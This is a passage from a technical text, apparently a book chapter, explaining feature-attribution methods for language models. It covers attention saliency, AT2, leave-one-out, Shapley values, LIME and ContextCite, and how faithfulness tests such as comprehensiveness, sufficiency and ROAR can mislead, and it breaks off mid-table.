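Attention and gradients can also work together. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli, 2018) studied a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper paired "A kid is playing in the garden" with three sentences, in which a kid is taking a nap there, having fun there, or having fun there with her family. The model correctly gave each pair a different label, but its attention maps looked much the same. The maps showed which words the model had matched between the sentences, but not how the matches affected its decision.

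Ghaeini and colleagues therefore computed the attention saliency of each pair of words:

attention saliency = |∂*S*/∂*e*ᵢⱼ|,

where *S* is the score of the model's decision and *e*ᵢⱼ is the raw attention score between word *i* of one sentence and word *j* of the other. These maps did differ. For the contradiction, they highlighted the match between "is playing" and "taking a nap". For the sentence that neither followed nor contradicted, they highlighted "kid" and "her family".

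The method also helped compare two models. Given "Mary ordered a book from amazon" and "A man ordered a book", a small model predicted no clear relation, while a larger one correctly predicted a contradiction. Their attention maps were again similar, but attention saliency showed that only the larger model's decision was sensitive to the match between "Mary" and "man".

Ghaeini and colleagues judged a handful of examples by eye, so their evidence is thin. Serrano and Smith's removal experiments offer broader support. Removing weights in order of weight times gradient often changed the decision after slightly fewer removals than ordering by gradient alone, and both methods usually needed fewer removals than ordering by weight. The invented example of "the" and "awful" suggests why. The gradient for each weight is the score the word's state would give by itself, so multiplying the two gives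 the word's contribution, which is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "the" and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for "awful". *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which applies the same multiplication to transformers but keeps only positive gradients.

### Learning which heads to use

A transformer has many attention heads in every layer, so someone who wants one score per word must decide how to combine their weights. Sarpong and Commey describe a standard method called attention rollout, which multiplies the layers together:

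rollout = product over all layers of (*A* + *I*)/2.

*A* is the table of a layer's attention weights, and *I* represents each token's own numbers, which the layer also carries forward. Suppose the second token of a text has weights of 0.6 on the first token and 0.4 on itself in each of two layers. Averaging *A* with *I* changes these to 0.3 and 0.7. After two layers, the first token's share in the second token is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. This calculation tracks how positions mix, but not how much each token's numbers matter to the output.

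Researchers usually average attention weights across heads, although heads differ a great deal. In one example in *RCStat* (2025), the best head in a layer highlighted the number the model needed, the average also highlighted several unrelated tokens, and the worst head highlighted mostly irrelevant ones.

Attribution with Attention, or AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, designed it to find which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's response. For each head, AT2 adds up the weights on the tokens of a sentence in the prompt and averages this total over the tokens of the response. It then multiplies each head's result by a coefficient for that head and adds the products:

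score of a sentence = Σ coefficient of head × attention from that head.

Here is an invented case with two heads, whose coefficients are 2 and 0.1:

| Sentence in the prompt | Head A | Head B | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the answer | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.805 |
| Is about something else | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

The plain average ranks the irrelevant sentence first, while AT2 relies mostly on head A and ranks the right one first.

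The coefficients come from deletion experiments. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 prompts with the model's responses. For each prompt they made 32 altered versions, hiding each token from the model with a probability of one half, and recorded how probable the original response remained. They then adjusted the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens matched the recorded probabilities as closely as possible. The experiments take about 64,000 forward passes, but they are needed only once for each model. Scoring a new response requires no deletions. The AT2 program is available on PyPI, a repository of Python software, with links to ready-trained coefficients for a few popular models.

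Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures to test the scores. The top-*k* drop is how much the log-probability of the response falls when the *k* highest-scoring parts of the prompt are removed; they used the top five. The linear datamodeling score covers the other parts as well. It is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of many random deletions, so a score of 1 means the method ranks all the deletions correctly.

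On both measures, AT2 consistently did better than averaging all the heads. The gap was especially clear for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model for which averaging worked poorly. AT2 did about as well as repeated deletion, which fits a new set of scores to each response and needs at least 32 forward passes to reach similar quality. AT2 took less than half the time of a single forward pass. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task.

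AT2's advantage over gradients is less certain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it with the sum of absolute gradients, which measures sensitivity, not with gradient×input or integrated gradients, which estimate contribution. Both of their measures also rely on deleting parts of the input, as does AT2's training, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) warns that these measures tend to favour methods based on deletion.

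In the 2019 dispute, Jain and Wallace and Serrano and Smith were right that a large attention weight doesn't establish that a word was important. But AT2 shows that a transformer's attention weights, taken together, contain enough information to predict fairly well what deleting a passage would do, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter used a simple network to find useful information in an LSTM's attention weights. Extracting that information takes thousands of deletions, so the map now requires extra computation. The coefficients are also only predictors. A head could have a high coefficient because its weights tend to fall on relevant text, even if the model makes little use of that head's output.

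Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two further limits of AT2. It may give high scores to words that favoured another likely token just as much, as can a saliency map of a single token's score. It also ignores interactions between parts of the prompt, so two sentences that both state the answer would be as hard to score as the synonyms "awful" and "terrible".

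## Deleting words and measuring the change

AT2 learns its coefficients by hiding parts of many prompts and recording how the output changes. Researchers can also experiment directly on the text they want to explain. The simplest such experiment gives the leave-one-out score:

leave-one-out score of word *i* = *f*(text) − *f*(text without word *i*),

where *f* is usually the probability of the label that the model gave the full text. Suppose a classifier gives "The plot drags and the acting is awful" a 97% probability of being negative. If the probability falls to 70% without "awful", the word scores 0.27. If it rises to 98% without "plot", that word scores −0.01. Anyone who can run the model and see its probabilities can compute these scores, without access to gradients or attention weights.

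### Ways to delete a word

"Without" can mean several things in the formula. Omitting the word moves the later words forward. Setting its embedding to zero keeps the other words in place but inserts a vector that belongs to no word. Software can also replace the word with a mask token or a different word. Replacing "awful" with "dull" measures only the difference between the two words' effects, so the score could be small even if the model relies heavily on "awful".

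All of these can produce out-of-distribution inputs, and omitting text can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

Scoring every word in a text of *n* words by deletion takes *n* + 1 forward passes, one for the full text and one for each deletion. Gradient×input approximates all the scores with one forward and one backward pass. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used this approximation in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* because it gave the same words to remove as actual deletion did.

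### Erasing words from film reviews

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) proposed measuring the effect of erasing a word. This avoids what the paper called the "overly strong assumption" behind gradient maps, that a model's score is a linear combination of its inputs. Jiwei Li and Dan Jurafsky had both worked on the 2015 study that drew such maps of "I hate the movie".

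Their importance score is a relative change:

importance = average of (*L* without the word − *L*) / *L*,

where *L* is −log(probability of the correct label) and the average covers every test sentence that contains the word. The score depends heavily on how confident the model was to begin with. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 gives a score of about 103, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.20 gives about 2.2.

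They applied the method to the same three kinds of network as in 2015, again trained on film reviews. For the bidirectional LSTM, the most important words were "masterpiece" (104), "sweetest" (47) and "dreadful" (44). Some other words scored as follows:

| Word | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| greatest | 9.5 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| worst | 7.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| hated | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
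| disaster | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the LSTMs focus better on sentiment words, presumably because their gates control the flow of information. Some of the difference may reflect confidence, since the same drop in probability counts for more in a model that was nearly certain to begin with.

Some words had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which has a negative label, "revelatory" scored −0.90. It would get that score if removing it raised the probability of the correct label from 0.10 to 0.79. Other examples were "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" and "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this". These words usually signal an opinion, but here the context cancels or reverses it. A developer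 could use such a list to decide which kinds of sentences to add to the training data.

The team also erased single numbers from the embeddings by setting them to zero. In GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained embeddings, the 31st number dominated almost every task they tried. When they removed it and retrained the models, the 26th became dominant. Both numbers correlated with how common a word is. Retraining without either one did not reduce performance, so a high erasure score shows what a particular trained model uses, not necessarily what the task requires.

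Finally, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a model's decision. Their hotel reviews averaged 120 words, which allows more than 10³⁶ combinations, far too many to test. They therefore trained a second model to select the words to remove, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. If the decision changed, its reward was 1 divided by the number of words removed (0.5 for two words, 0.1 for ten). Otherwise it received nothing. A further penalty discouraged scattered deletions, so the second model tended to remove whole phrases.

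The program found phrases about the aspect being rated, such as the rooms or the service. It needed more deletions for a bidirectional LSTM than for a memory network, a model that used attention over words and sentences. For the LSTM, it also sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. The team took this as a sign that the memory network was the better model, and it was more accurate, with 39.4% against the LSTM's 29.8% on room ratings, for example. But the program only approximates the smallest set of deletions, so a long list could also mean that it missed a shorter one.

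### When either word is enough

Leave-one-out scores avoid the linear assumption, but they can understate the importance of redundant words. In the two-synonym model, min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), removing either "awful" or "terrible" from a review that contains both leaves the score at 1, so both words get zero. Removing both reduces the score to 0. Each zero correctly measures the effect of deleting one word, but a reader of the map would conclude that neither word mattered.

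Shapley values solve this by averaging each word's effect on the score over every order in which the words could be added to an empty review. Whichever of "awful" and "terrible" comes first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each word averages 0.5 over the two orders, the same value that integrated gradients gives with an empty baseline.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they depend on the output for every possible subset of the words. A review of 20 words has 1,048,576 subsets. Practical methods therefore test a random selection of subsets and fit a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum with one weight per word, which becomes that word's score. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works this way and gives more influence to altered texts that are close to the original. It also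 favours formulas in which most weights are zero.

For the two synonyms, the best-fitting weighted sum over all four subsets is 0.25 + 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂:

| Words kept | Model's score | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Awful" only | 1 | 0.75 |
| "Terrible" only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

Each word again gets half a point, because the fit includes cases in which the other word is already missing. But the sum is wrong by 0.25 in every row. It also predicts that removing one word from the full review will lower the score by half a point, when the score actually stays the same.

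SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. One member, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's procedure with a particular rule for how much each altered text counts. If a text has *d* parts and *k* of them remain, the altered text has the weight

(*d* − 1) / [*C*(*d*, *k*) × *k* × (*d* − *k*)],

where *C*(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* parts out of *d*. With ten parts, a text that keeps nine counts 70 times as much as one that keeps five. Texts with almost everything or almost nothing left therefore have the most influence on the fit.

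ContextCite applies the idea to the prompts of language models, usually with sentences as the parts. It removes each sentence with a probability of one half, records how probable the model's original response remains, and repeats this 32 times or more. Since probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, it converts each one to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which has no limits. It then fits a weighted sum to these values, counting all the altered prompts equally. Like LIME, it favours sums with few nonzero weights.

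With 32 deletions, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the passes can run in parallel. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough for a prompt of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that the number needed depends mostly on how many sentences matter, often only a handful, and grows very slowly with the total number of sentences. Two sentences mattered in the Antarctica example, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects, so a weighted sum fitted well.

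ContextCite was less accurate when the parts were single words instead of sentences. A response may depend on many words, and words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. With sentences, ContextCite identified more influential parts of the prompt than Kernel SHAP did, especially when both used few deletions.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the weighted sum becomes inaccurate when many sentences contain the same information. Extending the two-synonym model shows how this could happen. If any one of four sentences is enough for a score of 1, Shapley values give each sentence 0.25. A fit that removes each sentence half the time gives each only 0.125, because another copy is usually present. With ten such sentences, the fit gives each about 0.002.

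Random deletions also make the scores vary, so two runs on the same sentence may highlight different words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that comes from LIME's sampling and fitting. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few deletions and testing whether the fitted sum predicts their effects.

### Fragments that keep the answer

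If low-scoring words are unimportant, removing them one by one should leave the words the model needs. Feng and colleagues tested this with a procedure they called input reduction. They repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring word and recomputed the scores, for as long as the model gave the same answer. They also tried several orders of removal to find the shortest text for which the model still gave that answer.

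One of their models answered questions about a passage. When the team cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions for this model shrank to 2.3 words on average. Another model decided whether a second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the second sentences shrank to 1.5 words on average. A third model answered questions about pictures, and those questions shrank to 2.3 words on average.

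The team then asked people to do the same tasks with either the full text or the fragment, using examples that the models had answered correctly. The last column is for new fragments after a change to the models' training:

| Task | Full text | Fragment | Fragment after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (F1) | 80.6% | 31.7% | 51.6% |
| One sentence follows from the other | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
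| Neither | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| One sentence contradicts the other | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| Questions about pictures | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

People also compared the fragments from input reduction with random fragments of the same length. They chose the input reduction fragments between 42% and 62% of the time, so the supposedly important words seemed little better than random ones.

Feng and colleagues argue that the models, rather than the scores, are often at fault here. One passage said that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the word with the lowest score was "Broncos". Without it, nobody could know which team the question meant, yet the model still chose Stanford with about the same confidence. The low leave-one-out score was therefore correct, and it exposed a fault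 in the model, which did not need the team's name to answer.

Feng and colleagues attribute such behaviour to overconfidence, because training rewards a model for confident answers to complete questions and doesn't train it to express uncertainty about fragments. Some fragments may also contain real clues that people miss. The team notes that the second sentences in the sentence-pair data contain patterns that help a model guess the label without the first sentence. A different model gave the same answer to 81.3% of the sentence-pair fragments, which would be less surprising if both models had learned those patterns. People also averaged about 47% accuracy on these fragments across the three labels, compared with 33% for guessing.

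Input reduction also shows that importance scores apply only to the text as it stands. In a question about a company that won free advertising, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one other word was removed. Similarly, the synonyms "awful" and "terrible" both start with a leave-one-out score of zero, but "terrible" scores 1 once "awful" is removed. A heat map looks like a list of separate contributions, so readers can't tell from it that removing one word could change the importance of the others.

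To reduce the overconfidence, the team continued training the models to answer ordinary texts correctly and to spread their probability as evenly as possible over the answers to fragments. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed. The new fragments were longer, and most were easier for people to use, as the table shows. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", which the model answered with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this benefit.

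### Counting neighbours

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, kept the models unchanged and replaced the measure of confidence. They ran every training example through the network and stored the example's internal representation at each layer. For a new text, they found the 75 closest stored examples at each layer and calculated conformity, the share of these examples with the predicted label. A word's score is the fall in conformity when the word is deleted. If 70 of the 75 neighbours at one layer are labelled "positive" with the word present and 40 without it, conformity at that layer falls by 0.4.

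Predicting labels from the neighbours was about as accurate as the ordinary method. On film reviews, for example, an LSTM was right 86.6% of the time with neighbours and 86.7% without. The conformity maps were sparser, highlighting 3.7 words on average in sentences of about 20 words, compared with 5.8 for ordinary leave-one-out and 5.3 for gradients.

The method also worked better for words whose meaning depends on context. The team put "terribly" in front of words such as "impressive" in 66 positive examples and ranked the words from most negative (1) to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 with gradients, 1.7 with ordinary leave-one-out and 7.9 with conformity.

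Wallace and colleagues judged most of the maps by how well they matched human intuition, which is evidence that the maps are plausible. It is less clear that they are faithful to the original classifier, because conformity explains a vote among training examples, which the original classifier doesn't use. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) accordingly lists nearest neighbours among the methods that explain a prediction by its training data.

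Redundancy remains a problem for conformity, and may be a bigger one. If a review praises a film in four ways, removing one of them hardly changes the review's neighbours, so the map may highlight nothing. Wallace and colleagues accept this in exchange for highlighting fewer irrelevant words.

### Sentences and documents

Leave-one-out scores have become popular again with large language models, which often answer questions from documents in the prompt. A user may want to know which sentence or document led to the answer. The score now measures how much the log-probability of the whole response falls when that source is removed. Each deletion requires another pass through the model, so scoring every sentence can take far more computation than generating the answer.

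Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, combine several shortcuts. They tested them mainly on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network):

| Shortcut | Result |
|---|---|
| Reuse stored calculations for the text before the deletion | About 1.6 times as fast, with almost identical scores |
| Score whole paragraphs, then only the sentences in the best ones | Paragraph scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of their sentences' scores |
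| Score the large model's response with a smaller model | Correlation with the large model's scores of 0.94 for 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for 1 billion |
| Let the smaller model choose ten sources for the large model to score | The 8-billion model's choices included 85% of the most influential sources |

For a document with ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, scoring every sentence takes 100 deletions. Scoring the paragraphs first takes ten deletions from the full document, and scoring the sentences in the two highest-scoring paragraphs takes another 20 from a text a fifth as long. Together, the shortcuts can be more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out and about 30 times as fast as generating the response.

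Starting with paragraphs could miss evidence that appears twice. If two paragraphs both state the answer, removing either one changes little, and the method might discard both. If both copies are in the same paragraph, those sentences would score near zero while the paragraph would score high. The correlation of 0.97 suggests that this second case was rare in the test data from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages.

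AttriBoT needed far less compute than ContextCite to reach the same accuracy, which Liu and colleagues measured by how well each method identified the sources with the highest exact leave-one-out scores. This measure put ContextCite at a disadvantage because ContextCite estimates the average effect of a deletion when other sentences may be missing too.

AttriBoT's shortcuts work well in practice but offer no guarantee. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can estimate every leave-one-out score without deleting each part in turn. Each part of the prompt has a setting from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully deleted), and raising it gradually reduces the attention that part receives. The output can then be written as a Taylor series in these settings. The first terms use the gradients at the full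 prompt, and the later terms describe curvature and interactions between parts. The algorithm estimates the later terms by changing all the settings at once in random directions, and calculates the few most uncertain scores exactly.

For a maximum error of about *ε*, the number of model evaluations is proportional to

√log(1/*ε*) / *ε*.

With *ε* = 0.01 this expression is about 215, whether the prompt has a thousand tokens or a hundred thousand. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their guarantee assumes that the later terms of the series shrink quickly, a property they call stability. Each evaluation takes longer than an ordinary pass because it computes several orders of derivatives.

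They tried the algorithm on a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a prompt of twelve short passages, only one of which contained the answer. The first four terms did shrink, and the estimates varied less than those of an earlier sketching method. The team calls the experiment a proof of concept and notes that twelve ordinary deletions might have been faster. The experiment doesn't show whether the assumption holds for long prompts or large models.

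### Learning to predict the scores

Another way to save time is to learn to predict leave-one-out scores. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) does this for System One models, language models adapted to choose among fixed answers in a single pass, without writing any text. It computes leave-one-out scores for the passages in about 45,000 training questions, then fits a weighted sum of attention weights to predict them, much as AT2 does. Unlike AT2, it includes attention from several positions before the end of the prompt, which accounted for most of the improvement over AT2.

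Once trained, the method needs no deletions and adds only 2–7% to the time of a typical decision. The team tested it on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the relevant evidence. These are the shares of questions for which the top-ranked passage matched the marked evidence, for two general language models that the team prompted to choose an answer:

| Method | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
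| Leave-one-out | 62.9% | 73.2% |
| LIME, 32 deletions | 66.2% | 71.6% |
| Kernel SHAP, 32 deletions | 54.4% | 54.0% |
| ContextCite, 128 deletions | 79.2% | 81.2% |
| Jevidence | 88.9% | 77.9% |

*Jevidence* usually beat the leave-one-out scores it was trained on. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues separated the questions for which deleting a single marked passage lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05. On these, *Jevidence* led by only 4.6 percentage points for the Gemma model, but on the rest it led by 34 to 42 points. The rest included questions with several passages of evidence that could replace one another, so the result measures the weakness illustrated by the two synonyms, this time on real documents.

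The questions also included some that the model could answer without the document. For these, a low leave-one-out score is correct, because the passage did not affect the answer. *Jevidence* still gets credit for highlighting the passage, because it aims to find evidence relevant to the question, whether or not the model used it. It could often find the right evidence even when the model's answer was wrong. That evidence helps a reader check the answer, but it may not show why the model got it wrong.

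## Testing maps by removing the words they highlight

Researchers also delete words to check maps that come from other methods. If the highlighted words mattered to the model, removing them should change its prediction. This is the most common test of faithfulness. It works on any text because nobody has to know in advance which words the map should highlight. But the prediction may also change for other reasons.

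### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two measures that most later tests use:

comprehensiveness = *f*(text) − *f*(text without the top words)

sufficiency = *f*(text) − *f*(top words alone),

where *f* is the probability of the label that the model gave the full text. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its top words lowers the probability a lot. It should have low sufficiency, because those words alone produce nearly the same probability as the full text. Here are two invented maps of "The plot drags and the acting is awful", which the model gives a 0.97 probability of being negative:

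| Top two words in the map | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drags, awful | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| the, plot | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Comprehensiveness handles synonyms better than leave-one-out scores do. If a map ranks both "awful" and "terrible" at the top, the tester removes them together, and the score of the two-synonym model falls from 1 to 0.

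A map ranks all the words, so the tester must decide how many count as the top ones. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in turn and averaged the results. They also scored random rankings for comparison. These are some of their comprehensiveness scores, for classifiers built on BERT:

| Ranking | Film reviews | Checking claims against sources | Sentence pairs |
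|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.081 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.437 |

LIME did best on all three tasks, and attention was hardly better than a random ranking on the claim-checking task. On the film reviews, though, attention agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked as evidence, so its map was more plausible even though it was less faithful by this test.

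### A test that resembles the method

LIME had an advantage on this test because it computes its scores from the effects of deleting words, which the test also measures. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, prove that no method can beat leave-one-out on two similar tests. One checks whether removing the top word changes the decision. The other compares the ranking of the scores with the ranking of the changes that single deletions cause. Leave-one-out scores are those changes, so the two rankings match by definition.

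Comprehensiveness is measured by removing several words together, so leave-one-out doesn't automatically score highest, but a program can search for the ranking that does. Zhou and Shah's program builds a ranking one word at a time, keeping the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. They used it to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency on a film-review classifier. Its rankings had an average comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.525 for integrated gradients, 0.509 for leave-one-out, 0.327 for the gradient norm and 0.218 for random rankings. The gradient norm may do badly partly because it can rank a word of praise highly in a negative review, and removing that word makes the review more negative.

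Zhou and Shah conclude from this that researchers who accept these measures as the definition of a good explanation should search directly for the best-scoring explanation instead of inventing other methods. They expected that such explanations might exploit quirks of the measure, but the explanations also did well on most other tests. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, likewise found that only a search aimed at the measure itself consistently beat random search.

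This is a reasonable position for a developer who wants to know which words are necessary for the prediction. It doesn't help settle whether LIME is more faithful than gradients in general, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change to the input, and removing a word is a large one.

The choice of what replaces a removed input can decide which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear models. When the tester sets inputs to zero, gradient×input, integrated gradients and leave-one-out are all optimal. When the tester adds random noise instead, plain gradients are optimal. For example, if the score is 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 2, setting *b* to zero changes the score by 2, and setting *a* to zero changes it by only 0.3. But adding 0.5 to *a* changes the score by 1.5, and adding 0.5 to *b* changes it by only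 0.5. In the paper's experiment with more than 15 attribution methods for images, the ranking also depended heavily on the replacement.

Text has the same problem. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that replacing words with a padding token favours methods that highlight words whose embeddings are far from that token's.

### Damage or missing information

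A more general objection is that a text with words cut out is out of distribution. The model's probability may fall because the text has lost important information, or because the model never learned to handle such text.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their image classifier was right 76.7% of the time on ordinary photographs, but only 0.5% of the time when they replaced a random 90% of each photograph with a constant value. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining 10% therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because the altered photographs were unfamiliar.

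Hooker and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show how this can mislead a tester. Each example had 16 numbers, only four of which carried information about the label. They removed the numbers in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Accuracy soon fell anyway, as if the ranking were good. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the useful numbers.

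Hase and colleagues add that a model's output for unfamiliar text depends partly on its random starting weights. Two models that agree on every ordinary review could give different outputs for "The plot and the acting is". Users expect a heat map to reflect what the model learned about reviews, not the weights it started with.

Unfamiliar text can also raise the model's confidence. In Feng and colleagues' question about Tesla, the model was more confident with the single word "did" than with the full question, which gives "did" a sufficiency of −0.13. A map that highlighted only "did" would therefore score better than the nominally perfect score of 0.

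High scores can be a warning sign. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested five attribution methods on texts from a different domain than the training data. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores were often higher than on texts from the training domain. Chrysostomou and Aletras call these higher scores misleading and recommend comparing every result with that of a random ranking.

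A developer could also exploit the problem. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports ways to inflate both measures without changing the model's predictions or explanations for ordinary texts. In an extreme hypothetical case, a model could output 0.97 for a complete review and 0 for any review with a gap in it. Every map of that review would then have a comprehensiveness of 0.97, but so would a random ranking of its words, and comparing the two would expose the trick.

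### Retraining after each removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester scores the inputs in every training and test example, removes the highest-scoring ones, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls further than after random removals, the removed inputs very probably contained useful information. For images, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings.

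If accuracy does not fall, the reason is less clear, because the remaining inputs may contain the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A map might correctly highlight "great", but a model retrained with that word masked can still recognise the opinion from "liked", so the map would appear to have failed.

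Their solution, Recursive ROAR, masks 10% of the tokens, retrains the model, computes a new map, masks another 10% and so on. Once "great" is masked, a faithful map of the new model should highlight "liked", which the next round masks. The final score compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from random masking. A score of 100% means accuracy drops immediately to the level it has when every token is masked, 0 means the method is no better than random, and a negative score means it is worse.

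Madsen and colleagues tested an LSTM with attention and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on eight datasets. These are the scores for three of them:

| Task and model | Attention | Gradient | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews, LSTM | 29.8% | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| IMDB reviews, RoBERTa | – | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| Sentence pairs, LSTM | 36.5% | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |
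| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | – | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Artificial stories, LSTM | 77.7% | 73.0% | 53.9% | 25.9% |
| Artificial stories, RoBERTa | – | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

For sentence pairs, integrated gradients had the highest score with RoBERTa and the lowest with the LSTM. No method was consistently best, so Madsen and colleagues advise measuring faithfulness separately for each model and task. They also conclude that integrated gradients was rarely good enough to justify taking about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients. Attention did well on most tasks, contrary to much of the work from 2019.

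Retraining produces a series of new models, so the result describes how well a method suits that type of model. It cannot show whether a particular map of the original model is right. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, 2,700 in all. Few people could do this with a large language model.

Masking can also reveal the correct label. If the maps highlight "bad" in negative reviews and the tester masks it there, the word may remain only in positive reviews, in phrases such as "not bad". The retrained model can then learn to associate "bad" with praise, and accuracy could rise even though an important word was removed. Madsen and colleagues argue that this can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a different bias in tests on images, where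 retraining consistently favours blurry maps.

### Models that have learned to accept gaps

A model trained once on texts with missing words learns to handle gaps, so testers can then remove any words without retraining it. When Hase and colleagues trained classifiers this way, accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 percentage points, while robustness to missing words improved by up to 22.9 points. Comprehensiveness was up to 24 points lower than for ordinary models, which suggests that much of the usual fall in probability comes from damage to the text.

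*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies the idea to models such as BERT, whose original training included the mask token. Unlike in ROAR, testers examine the same model that users receive. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes EVAL-X, an evaluation that instead trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and gives it only the highlighted words. This can show whether the words contain enough information to predict the label, but not whether the original model used them.

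*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* extends the approach to a fairly large model, Steerling-8B. This diffusion language model has 8 billion parameters, and its training included texts with any share of the words masked. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

These tests require control over how the model is trained. An auditor who receives a finished chatbot can't run them, because training it further on masked text would change the model under examination. A model could also learn to guess the missing words from the rest of the text. Removing "awful" from "The plot drags and the acting is awful" would then have little effect, because "drags" already suggests what follows.

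### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests remove words at random, with probabilities that depend on the map. For example, Zhao and Shan (2024) keep each token with a probability equal to its score and otherwise set its embedding to zero. For comprehensiveness, they instead remove each token with that probability. The results therefore reflect the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

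Huang and Chan noticed that the test favours methods whose scores are high on average. Suppose two methods score the same four words:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
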